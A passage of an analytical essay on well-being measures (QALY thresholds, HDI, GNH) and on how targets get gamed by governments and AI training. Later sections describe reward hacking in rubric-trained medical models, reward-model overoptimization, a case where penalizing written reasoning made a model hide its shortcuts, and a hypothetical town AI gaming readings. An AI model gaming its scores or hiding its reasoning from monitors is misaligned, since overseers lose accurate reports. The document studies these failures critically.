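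In its slides, NICE (2025) openly presented the new threshold as government support for the pharmaceutical sector. Ministers had no power to set the threshold, so they changed the regulations to give themselves that power. The government defended this in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), arguing that elected politicians should decide how much to spend on new treatments. Of 203 people and organizations that responded to its consultation, 76% opposed its plan to let NICE make the resulting changes without consulting on them. Several respondents also wanted ministers to be able to lower the discount rate, which would make long-lasting benefits count for more.

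A QALY threshold exists to show what a drug is worth to patients. If ministers raise it to attract factories, a committee can no longer use it to judge whether a drug does more good than the care it displaces. The government has a point that a budget is a political decision, and ministers may think that jobs and trade are worth some loss of health. AstraZeneca paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge in September 2025 over British drug prices, and after the deal it announced £300 million of investment. But the 2025 increase in the threshold was mostly a concession, and an open subsidy to the industry would have left the threshold's meaning intact.

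The amount of harm it will do is far less certain. Cross and colleagues estimate that the whole deal will cost the English health service £44.7 billion by 2036 and lead to about 229,000 excess deaths. They also write that £44 billion spent on existing services could prevent more than 287,000 deaths, so their figures for nearly the same sum differ by a quarter. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that the government disputed similar calculations and said the deal would not take essential funding from frontline services. But the health department has said that the money will come from a budget increase agreed before the deal, and it could have spent that increase on something else.

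Critics replied in *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* (2026) that the estimate gives no value to the medicines the money will buy, or to drugs that companies might otherwise launch late in Britain or not at all. They applied the same method to the recent pay rise for resident doctors and got 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, which they consider absurd. The comparison shows that the method cannot give a net figure for any policy, because it counts only the harm from diverting money. That harm is still real, since a pay rise larger than the budget allows for leaves less money for treatment, but it makes sense to estimate the benefits of the pay rise too.

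In December, NICE also announced a change to the formula itself, a new set of quality weights based on the five-level questionnaire. Cross and colleagues say the new method will credit medicines with more QALYs for the same benefit. But Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on behalf of the industry's trade association that the change could restrict access to drugs that improve patients' lives without extending them.

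Both could be right if the new weights for poor health are higher than the old ones. Suppose the weight for a painful illness rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A drug that gives patients five more years with the illness used to add 2 QALYs and now adds 3. A drug that relieves the pain for five years, raising the weight to 0.9, used to add 2.5 and now adds 1.5. The trade-off is the same as in the disability case, and here the results of a public survey determine which patients' drugs become easier to approve.

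## National well-being indices

A QALY combines only length of life and health. Some governments and international bodies also try to measure how well a whole country is doing, which includes other goods such as education and income. Several publish a composite index, which combines measures of several goods into a single number. Even when every figure in the index is accurate, its formula can make a bad trade-off between goods look like progress. Governments could also falsify the figures, although few have had much reason to so far.

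### Two indices and a dashboard

The best-known composite index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It covers life expectancy, schooling and income per person. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how to convert each to a score between 0 and 1. A life expectancy of 20 years scores 0 and one of 85 years scores 1, so Benin's life expectancy of 60.8 years gives it a health score of (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.628. With scores of 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, its HDI is 0.515.

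The education score measures years of schooling, not how much pupils learn. Income enters as a logarithm, so doubling a low income adds as much to the score as doubling a high one, up to a cap of $75,000 per person.

Little money depends directly on a country's HDI, but a high one brings prestige. UNDP calls human development "very high" when the HDI is 0.800 or above. In December 2026, the state-run Global Times reported that China, with an HDI of 0.813, was the first country to have climbed from the "low" group to the "very high" one (Shen, 2026, *China enters very high human development group*). The global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020 (UNDP, *Human Development Report 2026*).

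The same report introduced a separate Nature Relationship Index. Countries with low HDIs average 0.62 on it and those with very high HDIs average 0.61, so a high HDI doesn't indicate that a country treats nature well. A government that pursued only the HDI would have a target that leaves out nature.

Despite its name, Bhutan's Gross National Happiness (GNH) index covers much more than feelings. Its nine domains include psychological well-being, health, education, time use, culture and good governance (OPHI, 2023). Surveyors use 33 indicators to measure how far each person has enough in these domains, and anyone who reaches 66% counts as happy.

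Bhutan's Gross National Happiness (GNH) index counts each happy person as 1 and everyone else as their own percentage score. In 2022, 48.08% of people were happy and the rest averaged 57.89%, so the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators as Possible CC Adaptation Indicators* calculates the index as 0.4808 + (0.5192 × 0.5789) = 0.781.

This formula has a cut-off at 66%, much like a pass mark. A person who moves from 65% to 66% goes from counting as 0.65 to 1, while a person who moves from 45% to 46% adds only 0.01. Someone already at 66% can add nothing more.

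Bhutan uses GNH as a framework for its five-year plans, according to *Gross National Happiness (GNH)*, which gives the index some influence over policy, though the connection is much looser than a payment for each point. The index rose from 0.756 in 2015 to 0.781 in 2022 because gains in other indicators outweighed losses in two cultural ones. Over that period, cultural participation fell by 14.3 percentage points and Driglam Namzha, the traditional code of etiquette, by 12.2, according to Asia News Network (2023).

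By 2026, Bhutan's government was more urgently worried about a falling birthrate and young people leaving to look for opportunities abroad. Tuoi Tre News' *Bhutan battles 'existential' population crisis with birth drive* (2026) describes cash payments to families who have more children. Emigration could also distort the Gross National Happiness (GNH) index, because a survey of people in Bhutan leaves out anyone who has moved away. If dissatisfied people are the most likely to leave, GNH could rise without anyone's life improving.

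A dashboard shows several measures side by side without combining them. The United Kingdom's statistics office publishes one with dozens of measures, from healthy life expectancy to self-reported life satisfaction, but no formula ties budgets to them. New Zealand's government went further in 2019, when it presented a "Wellbeing Budget" and asked ministers to justify new spending partly by its effect on well-being. Ministers still made the decisions, though. The government that took office in late 2023 dropped the title.

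### How combining goods sets a price on each

Anyone who combines several goods into one number has to decide how much of one good makes up for a loss of another. This applies to rating countries and to rating the effect of AI systems on human flourishing, as some developers have tried to do. These trade-offs depend on the weights and on the type of average.

Suppose a country scores 90 for health, 90 for education and 30 for income. The arithmetic mean of these scores is 70, and the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is about 62.

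| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 90, 80, 40 | 70 | 66 |
| 90, 90, 30 | 70 | 62 |
| 100, 100, 10 | 70 | 46 |

With the arithmetic mean, a point is worth the same in every good, so a country can make up for even a collapse in one by improving another. With the geometric mean, a point is worth more where the score is low. If income scores 30 and the other two goods score 90, one more point for income raises the mean about as much as three more for health. The harm done by the teacher who gave all ten hours to arithmetic also depended on whether a point was worth more where the score was low.

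UNDP switched the HDI from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010. Critics had complained for years that the old formula treated health, education and income as perfect substitutes. The geometric mean makes it harder for two high scores to offset a very low one, which seems an obvious improvement.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then a research director at the World Bank, calculated how the change affected the value of a year of life in the index, measured as the extra income per person that would keep a country's HDI the same if its life expectancy fell by a year. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, this was $0.51. In the richest countries it was about $9,000, more than 17,000 times as much, although their average incomes were at most 460 times as high. A policy that shortened everyone's life in Zimbabwe by a year and raised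 annual income per person by 52 cents would have increased the country's HDI.

This happens because the HDI is a geometric mean, which responds to proportional changes in its component scores. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the bottom of UNDP's scale that its income score was nearly zero, and a tiny gain could raise that score by a large proportion. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the score, and doubling any of the three scores raises the HDI by 26%.

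Most countries are farther from the bottom. With Benin's figures and the current formula, about $365 more per person, almost 10% of average income, would make up for a lost year of life. With the arithmetic mean, it would take about $410. Whether either amount is too low is a moral question, but neither is absurd in the way that 51 cents is.

In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) found that the index's 2010 formula overvalues schooling, treating an extra year as worth many times the income it adds.

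The geometric mean also makes the same health gain raise the HDI more in countries with higher education and income scores. Suppose two countries both score 0.6 for health, but one scores 0.9 for both education and income while the other scores 0.3 for both. An extra year of life expectancy raises the HDI about twice as much in the first country. With an arithmetic mean, the two increases would be equal. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, called Ravallion's criticism of the new formula "compelling".

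### UNDP's reply

In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, replied that the critics had misread it. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, rather than social welfare. On this view, a year of life has a high price in Qatar because additional income does very little for the capabilities of people who are already rich, so it takes a lot of income to match a year of life. The high price does not mean that a Qatari life is worth more. He added that societies may value things other than capabilities, so nobody should read the trade-offs as values.

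Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that UNDP could hardly claim that trade-offs did not matter when it had changed the formula because it disliked the old ones. He also showed that another formula, the Chakravarty index, would have ended perfect substitution without placing such a low value on a year of life in poor countries. However, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* found that although the Chakravarty index has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, it ranks countries less sensibly.

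Rodríguez's defense of the HDI works best when the index is used only as a description. If a government uses it to compare the country with its neighbors, the monetary value the index implicitly places on a year of life in Zimbabwe has little practical effect. If the government tries to raise its HDI, that value determines which policies succeed, regardless of what UNDP meant the index to measure. Ravallion pointed out that a poor country whose health system had collapsed could still improve its HDI with a little economic growth, and it could do so without falsifying any data.

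A dashboard doesn't need fixed weights because nobody adds its measures up. A finance minister choosing between hospitals and schools still needs weights but may never state them. The minister can also publicize whichever measures rose.

### Why a happiness target might corrupt the survey

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who helped establish research on happiness, oppose making it a target. In *Happiness and public choice* (2010), they accept that surveys measure happiness reasonably well while little depends on the answers. But they argue that once a government sets out to maximize total happiness, it will manipulate the index and citizens will answer strategically.

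The first prediction is based on what governments have done with other statistics. Some lowered the official unemployment rate by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. Several used accounting tricks to meet the requirement for joining Europe's monetary union that budget deficits not exceed 3% of national income. A government that can't improve its score on one happiness measure could also switch to another, since researchers have devised many.

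Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, list ways a government could manipulate a national well-being index. It could leave prisoners out of the survey and include tourists. It could follow up with people who had not replied in prosperous areas but not in areas of high unemployment. It could also reorder the questions, throw out very unhappy answers as insincere, or change the answers. Nobody could check an altered answer against the facts, because only the respondent knows how satisfied they are.

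The second prediction is that citizens will use the survey to reward or punish the government. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government might claim to be less happy than she is, and a supporter of the government might claim to be happier. Neither loses anything by lying. Frey and Gallus acknowledge that the overall effect could be to raise or lower reported happiness, depending on how many people do each.

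The argument that governments would distort the answers is stronger than the argument that citizens would. Bhutan surveyed 11,052 people in 2022. In a sample that large, one person who answers 0 instead of 5 on a ten-point scale lowers the average by less than 0.0005, so a respondent who wanted to change policy would have little reason to lie. People might still lie to express anger, just as many vote without expecting to decide the election. Frey and Gallus conclude that a happiness index "can no longer be trusted" once it becomes a policy goal, but this goes further than their argument supports, because they show that governments and citizens would have reasons to distort the answers but not how large the distortion would be.

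Frey and Stutzer also object to the goal of maximizing national happiness. They imagine a government that raises happiness by giving everyone a "happiness pill", and argue that this goal cannot settle whether doing so would be acceptable. An objective list gives a reason to refuse, as it does with the billionaire's pill.

### What carries over to life expectancy

Only part of this argument applies to objective components. Demographers calculate life expectancy from deaths, so citizens cannot change it by answering a survey strategically. Governments can still distort the figures, but outsiders have better ways of checking them than of checking survey answers.

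| Component | Can citizens misreport it? | How a government could distort it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Yes, easily | Choose who answers, reword questions, alter replies | A second survey, which is open to the same strategic answers |
| Years of schooling | Only in household surveys | Exaggerate enrolment | Independent household surveys |
| Life expectancy | No | Fail to record deaths | Censuses and surveys that ask families about deaths |
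| National income | Hardly | Overstate growth | Trade records, satellite images |

Who does the calculation also matters. For the HDI, UNDP takes life expectancy from the UN's own population estimates, so a health ministry cannot simply announce a higher figure. The estimates still depend partly on national data, and demographers have to guess when a country records few of its deaths. Income figures come from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN, which rely heavily on what governments report.

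There is hardly any direct evidence that a government has gamed the HDI or GNH, and Frey and Stutzer's own examples concern unemployment and deficits. The most likely reason is that few governments have attached significant consequences to these indices. No ministry loses its funding when the HDI stagnates, whereas officials who received $20 for each additional vaccinated child did exaggerate the number vaccinated. The lack of evidence therefore does not show that well-being indices would remain reliable as targets with real stakes. The closest evidence comes from a ranking of business regulations and official figures for economic growth, which do not measure well-being but matter a great deal to governments.

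### First analogue: the Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Governments wanted a high rank to attract investors. In June 2020, staff internally reported irregularities in the data, and the World Bank paused the next edition. It then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

The investigators found that China was due to rank 85th in the 2018 edition. According to an extract on the economics blog niepelt.ch, people at the Bank tried to raise that rank in the days before publication, for example by including data from Hong Kong. When this failed, staff changed China's data on starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. China ranked 78th in the published report, with a score of 65.3, according to Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report*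 (2021). The irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions also affected Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

The Bank was asking its member countries for more capital at the time, and it expected China to play a key part. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that the investigators described pressure from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Kim, and alleged that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, became directly involved. Georgieva, who had since become head of the IMF, said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. The IMF's board later decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and kept her in the job. The World Bank (2021) ended the Doing Business report in September 2021.

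Frey and Stutzer expected governments to manipulate their own statistics, but the changes to Doing Business happened inside the World Bank, which compiled the ranking. Campbell's cost-of-living index seemed safe partly because the agency that compiled it had no stake in the result. The World Bank did not appear in its own ranking, but it wanted money from a country that did. UNDP also depends on governments for funds, so formal independence might not protect the HDI if countries began to care about it as much as they cared about Doing Business.

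### Second analogue: growth seen from space

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) checks official figures for economic growth against satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night. Richer places tend to use more light, and a finance ministry has little control over the satellite data.

The relationship between light and income is too loose for brightness to show a country's true growth, so Martinez instead asked whether that relationship differs between democracies and autocracies. For example, if a 10% increase in light comes with an average of 3% more reported income in democracies but 4% more in autocracies, either autocracies' economies use light differently or their governments exaggerate.

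The Becker Friedman Institute's research summary, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, describes Martinez's study of 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, which used data on night-time light and a standard index of political freedom. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported higher GDP growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

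Martinez found that differences in electrification, the quality of statistics offices and economic structure, such as dependence on oil, could not explain the gap between autocracies and democracies.

The timing of the gap is better evidence. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez reported that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become too rich to qualify for certain foreign aid. Governments lose a reason to look poor when they stop qualifying for that aid. An innocent difference in how countries use light seems unlikely to follow the same pattern. But the estimate is an average across many countries, so it does not show that any particular government lied.

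Exaggerating growth would also raise a country's HDI, but not by much, because income enters the formula as a logarithm. If an economy grew by 2% a year for 21 years and its government reported 2.7%, reported income would end up about 15% too high. For a country with Benin's scores, that would raise the HDI from 0.515 to about 0.522, slightly more than the global HDI used to rise in a year.

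## AI systems trained or judged on measures of human benefit

Governments have had little reason to game well-being indices because little depends on them, whereas AI training uses scores to shape a model's behavior directly. The model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers repeat this many thousands of times. If some feature of an answer raises the score without improving the answer, training reinforces that feature too. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend.

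### Grading answers on seven goods

The Flourishing AI Benchmark judges AI systems by something close to an objective list of what is good for people. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) rate models' answers on character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Most of these would fit on a list like Parfit's, but happiness depends on how people feel, and money is mainly a means to other things.

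More than three-quarters of the 1,229 questions have known answers and come mostly from existing exams. The rest ask for advice, such as how to build deeper relationships, and AI judges grade the replies. Each dimension's score combines the model's accuracy on known-answer questions, the quality of its advice on that dimension, and the quality of any advice on other dimensions that touches on it. For example, if a model answers a question about retirement savings by suggesting a talk with the family, the reply also counts toward relationships. Like the Human Development Index, the benchmark uses a geometric mean, first to combine these three measures and then to combine the seven dimension scores.

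They tested 28 models. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 72, below the pass level of 90, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". Developers have since replaced most of these models, but the scores still show how the measure behaves. The table compares o3 with a very small model from Meta.

| Model | Health questions with known answers | Judged health advice |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78 | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23 | 88 |

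The health questions with known answers each have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The small model apparently knew almost no medicine, but the judges rated its health advice nearly as highly as o3's.

The judges' rubric helps explain this. None of its 25 yes-or-no questions directly addresses whether the advice is correct. Three questions about whether the reply reflects the principles of flourishing carry 40% of the available points, while citing sources for facts earns less than 2%. The geometric mean limits the resulting distortion, because the small model's poor exam results bring its overall health score down to 54, compared with 83 for o3. Training a model on the judges' scores alone would remove this safeguard.

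The pass level is also stricter than it looks. Hilliard and colleagues convert the judges' points to a 100-point scale using 32.5 as the maximum, but the positive weights they list add up to 30.25. Unless the list contains a misprint, a perfect reply would score about 93.

The choice of goods matters as much as the scoring. Tyler VanderWeele, the Harvard researcher whose work the benchmark builds on, regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a part of it. The benchmark's designers, who include staff of a Bible-translation organization, added faith as a separate dimension. Models score lowest on faith, and without it o3 would score 78 instead of 72. Because the total is a geometric mean, one more point for faith would raise o3's total nearly twice as much as one more point for health. A developer who wanted to raise its model's ranking might therefore train it to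 bring up religion more often, even when users ask about unrelated subjects such as mortgages and may not welcome it. There is no sign that anyone has done this.

Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that they grade advice and do not measure what happens to people who follow it. Measuring that would require tracking users for a long time.

### Putting flourishing into the objective

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose making flourishing part of what an AI system maximizes. In their formula, R = αΠ + βF, Π is a conventional goal such as profit or engagement, F is flourishing, and α and β are their weights. F is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. They suggest that flourishing should become the dominant goal as AI makes other things abundant.

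A weighted sum lets a gain in one good make up for any loss in another. UNDP removed this property from the Human Development Index in 2010. Ruan and colleagues address the problem by having an organization check three things before it expands its use of an AI system: that no dimension has fallen below an agreed minimum, that no affected group has suffered an unacceptable loss, and that the result holds under other reasonable weights. In their hypothetical example, a company's AI tools raise output by 15% and cut errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy and find less meaning in their jobs. The company would have to redesign the work before expanding its use of the tools.

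Managers could apply these checks when they review a project, but the checks are not in the formula, so a system trained to maximize R would not be rewarded for passing them. Ruan and colleagues do not claim that their main measure, the gain in flourishing divided by its cost, is ready to be used alone as a reward function. Nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial.

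Surveys are too slow and expensive for companies adopting AI quickly, so the proposal adds records such as sickness absence and the use of mental-health services. Ruan and colleagues warn that these figures can be ambiguous, since more people may use a service because they feel worse or because it has become easier to reach. A system rewarded for reducing sickness absence could do so by making staff healthier or by making them afraid to stay at home when ill.

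### Rewards that rise and then fall

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI tested what happens when a language model is heavily optimized for an imperfect score. They studied reward models, which are AI models trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one. As optimization continued, the small reward model's scores for its answers kept rising, while the large one's scores rose and then fell.

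They fitted a simple curve to this pattern. In one method, they generated many answers and kept the one that the small model rated highest. The true score is then roughly d(α − βd), where d measures how far this selection moves the answers from what the language model would normally produce, and α and β are constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for instance, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to its starting level when d is 10. Larger reward models reduced the problem but did not remove it.

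Also in 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt gave AI agents deliberately flawed rewards in simulated environments. In one, the agent set restrictions during an epidemic, and its reward left out the political backlash against them. In another, the agent chose insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and its reward counted the risk to the patient's health but not the cost of treatment. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and did worse on the true objective, sometimes after a sudden change in behavior. The omitted factors correspond to the unlisted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Because the flaws were deliberate, the experiments don't show how often developers make such mistakes.

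### Written rubrics and HealthBench

Developers have turned to rubrics partly because nobody can read a learned reward model to find out what it rewards. A rubric is a list of criteria that people can inspect and dispute. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of available points the answer earns.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses rubrics to evaluate medical answers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians who had practiced across 60 countries helped develop it. Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old with a fever. A physician might award 8 points for advising urgent care, 4 for asking how high the temperature is and 3 for listing warning signs, and subtract 6 for recommending aspirin. An answer that only advised urgent care and asked about the temperature would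 earn 12 of the 15 possible points, or 80%.

A longer answer can meet more criteria. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical AI model, gives scores on the hardest HealthBench questions with and without a penalty for length. Without the penalty, KMed-31B ranked above OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With the penalty, it scored 25, compared with 41 for GPT-5.6-sol and 32 for Claude Opus 5. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, while GPT-5.6-sol's averaged 1,700.

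In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, but groups of answers that averaged about 230 and 520 characters had almost identical average scores. The judges seem to have rewarded answers for the criteria they covered rather than for length itself. The answers in both groups were very short, however, and a rubric that rewards coverage still gives a model an incentive to keep adding material.

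A newer version, HealthBench Professional, subtracts about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system whose developers responded to this penalty by finding which answer lengths scored best and telling the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, which alone would reduce the penalty by nearly 5 points. The developers were tuning the system to the scoring rule, but they also told it to cut filler and keep drug doses and warning signs. If it followed those instructions, the shorter answers were also better for doctors.

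### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Training a model on a rubric puts more pressure on the rubric than using it to evaluate a finished model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, using an inexpensive AI judge to provide the reward. Every 20 steps, they had both that judge and a stronger one grade the model's answers to the hard HealthBench questions, which were not in its training data.

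The stronger judge's score rose to a peak of 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising, to 72%. By step 600, the gap between them had grown from 29 points to 44. In a separate run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The stronger judge also makes mistakes, so the size of the gap between the two judges' scores proves little. But if it were always too strict by the same amount, its scores would be lower throughout and would not fall while the other judge's rose. The model's answers had also become more alike and more like templates. For example, a tidy opening summary can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" regardless of what follows.

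In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated reward hacking caused by judges that misapply a rubric from reward hacking caused by rubrics that leave things out, a distinction earlier experiments had mostly not made. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong judge and used a panel of three leading AI models as a check.

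With the weak judge, the model increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. Early in medical training, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit. By the end, it rejected 65%. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge's most common error was to give credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, for example if a criterion required a drug and its dose and the answer named only the drug.

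HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. As with Kentucky's mathematics scores, part of the improvement measured by the weak judge was real.

A better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. The three panel models preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of questions when they compared answers using the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. The table shows how their ratings on a seven-point scale changed after training.

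| Quality | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it can go wrong. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted material. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76% and 23%. During training, answers grew much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

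Mahmoud and colleagues call this explanation correlational because they did not vary the balance of the rubrics. Longer answers can also contain more false claims without a higher rate of error, and AI judges may penalize long answers more than patients would. No doctors compared the answers as a whole, and each result comes from a single training run on a fairly small model. Still, the same judges reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, which is hard to attribute to the judges' ability.

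Newer work has also reduced the problem somewhat. Yang and colleagues randomly ignored 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a model could not rely on the same trick every time. In the later part of the science run, this raised the average score from the stronger judge by up to 7 points, but the score still fell 16 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes an attempt to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

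Adding penalties to a rubric that has too few can teach a model to hide what it does. Google described such a case in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehavior. In one training run, Google accidentally penalized this written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The reasoning had worked as an audit measure while no reward or penalty depended on it, but the penalty made it a target.

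### AI tutors and exams without AI

Most of these experiments used another AI model to check quality. Education allows a more direct check, because pupils can practice with an AI tutor and then take an exam without it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on AI access with nearly a thousand high-school students solving mathematics problems. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large school in Turkey in the fall of 2023, in four 90-minute sessions. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions to guide students instead of doing the work for them. A third had only textbooks and notes. The table sets the third group's average at 100 on each measure.

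| Group | Practice problems, with the tool | Later exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Practice scores normally reflect what students know reasonably well, but here the tool did part of the work. A school choosing between textbooks and GPT Base by practice scores would have picked GPT Base, which left students knowing less. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but brought no clear gain in the exam. Its guidance prevented most of the harm that GPT Base did, which practice scores alone could not have shown.

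Unrestricted access does not always do harm, though. Fischer, Rau and Rilke ran a randomized experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to read on their own. The experiment restricted when students could use the tutor, whereas Bastani and colleagues changed how the tutor replied. University students working toward a reward may also have been less tempted to rely on the tool instead of thinking for themselves.

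The trials reported in 2026 also disagree. In Sierra Leone, Google and the organization Fab AI asked teachers to use a version of Gemini designed for guided learning in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations among 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates this to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That conversion implies that students normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, so the number of years is large partly because typical progress is slow.

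*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations from AI tools that instructors had designed for their own courses. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The researchers chose assessments on which AI could not help, mostly supervised pen-and-paper exams. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, and found equivalent gains.

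*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied struggling students in 18 Tennessee middle schools who used Khan Academy's practice exercises together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. It found gains of only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for the exercises alone. In the trial, 96% of students tried the tutor at least once, which a company could easily report as success. But the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

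These trials differ in the tool, the students, how much they used it and what the comparison group did, so an average of the results would mean little. The better results mostly come from settings where teachers built the tool into lessons or students had a strong reason to learn, but there are too few trials to be confident that these conditions explain the better results. None of the trials trained an AI system to raise students' scores. A company that did so would have to choose which score to use, and practice results and usage figures are available daily, much more often than results from supervised exams, which may be held once a term.

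An exam or a grading rubric can also miss some of what students gained. In an experiment reported by OpenAI, students recommended ways for a university store to attract more customers. Those who had first done a critical-thinking exercise scored no higher on the rubric, which covered only two marketing goals. But they explained more clearly when their ideas might fail, and as a group they proposed a wider range of ideas. Training a tutor on that rubric would not have rewarded it for offering the exercise.

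## What the institutional record predicts for an AI given a list of goods

Suppose a town council asks one AI system to raise knowledge, health and friendship. The town has 1,000 pupils and 20,000 adults. The system tutors the pupils, books clinic appointments, tells nurses whom to visit and organizes social events, and it can write to the town's records. The council chooses a measure for each good:

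- For knowledge, the share of pupils who score at least 60 in the town exam.
- For health, the share of adults whose latest systolic blood pressure reading is below 140.
- For friendship, the share of adults who meet friends at least four times a month, according to a log that the system keeps.

The system's score is the average of these three percentages, and its developer keeps training it to raise the score.

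The formula sets a trade-off between the goods even before anyone games it. One percentage point is ten pupils or 200 adults, so getting ten pupils past the pass mark counts as much as getting 200 adults' blood pressure under control. The council may never have considered whether it agrees with that trade-off.

The system can raise the health figure by improving people's health, for example by reminding them to take their pills, or by booking more blood pressure readings. Suppose a man's blood pressure averages 145 and his readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 8. One reading has about a 27% chance of coming out below 140. If the clinic measures him up to five times and stops at the first reading below 140, the chance of getting one rises to about 79%, without anyone falsifying a reading or improving his health.

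### Six predictions for the town

Crude targets have often done some good, so the town should probably expect real gains. American pupils learned more mathematics under the No Child Left Behind Act, and England's four-hour target apparently saved lives. The table lists what else the institutional record suggests would happen.

| Failure | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow coaching | Marks rise more on the town exam than on an unrewarded exam on the same syllabus | High |
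| Effort bunched at cut-offs | Unusually many adults have exactly four meetings a month or a reading just below 140 | High |
| Neglect of hard cases | Patients at 145 get more of the nurses' extra time than patients at 180 | Moderate |
| Unlisted goods run down | Something the council did not list, such as sleep or music, declines | Moderate that something would, low about what |
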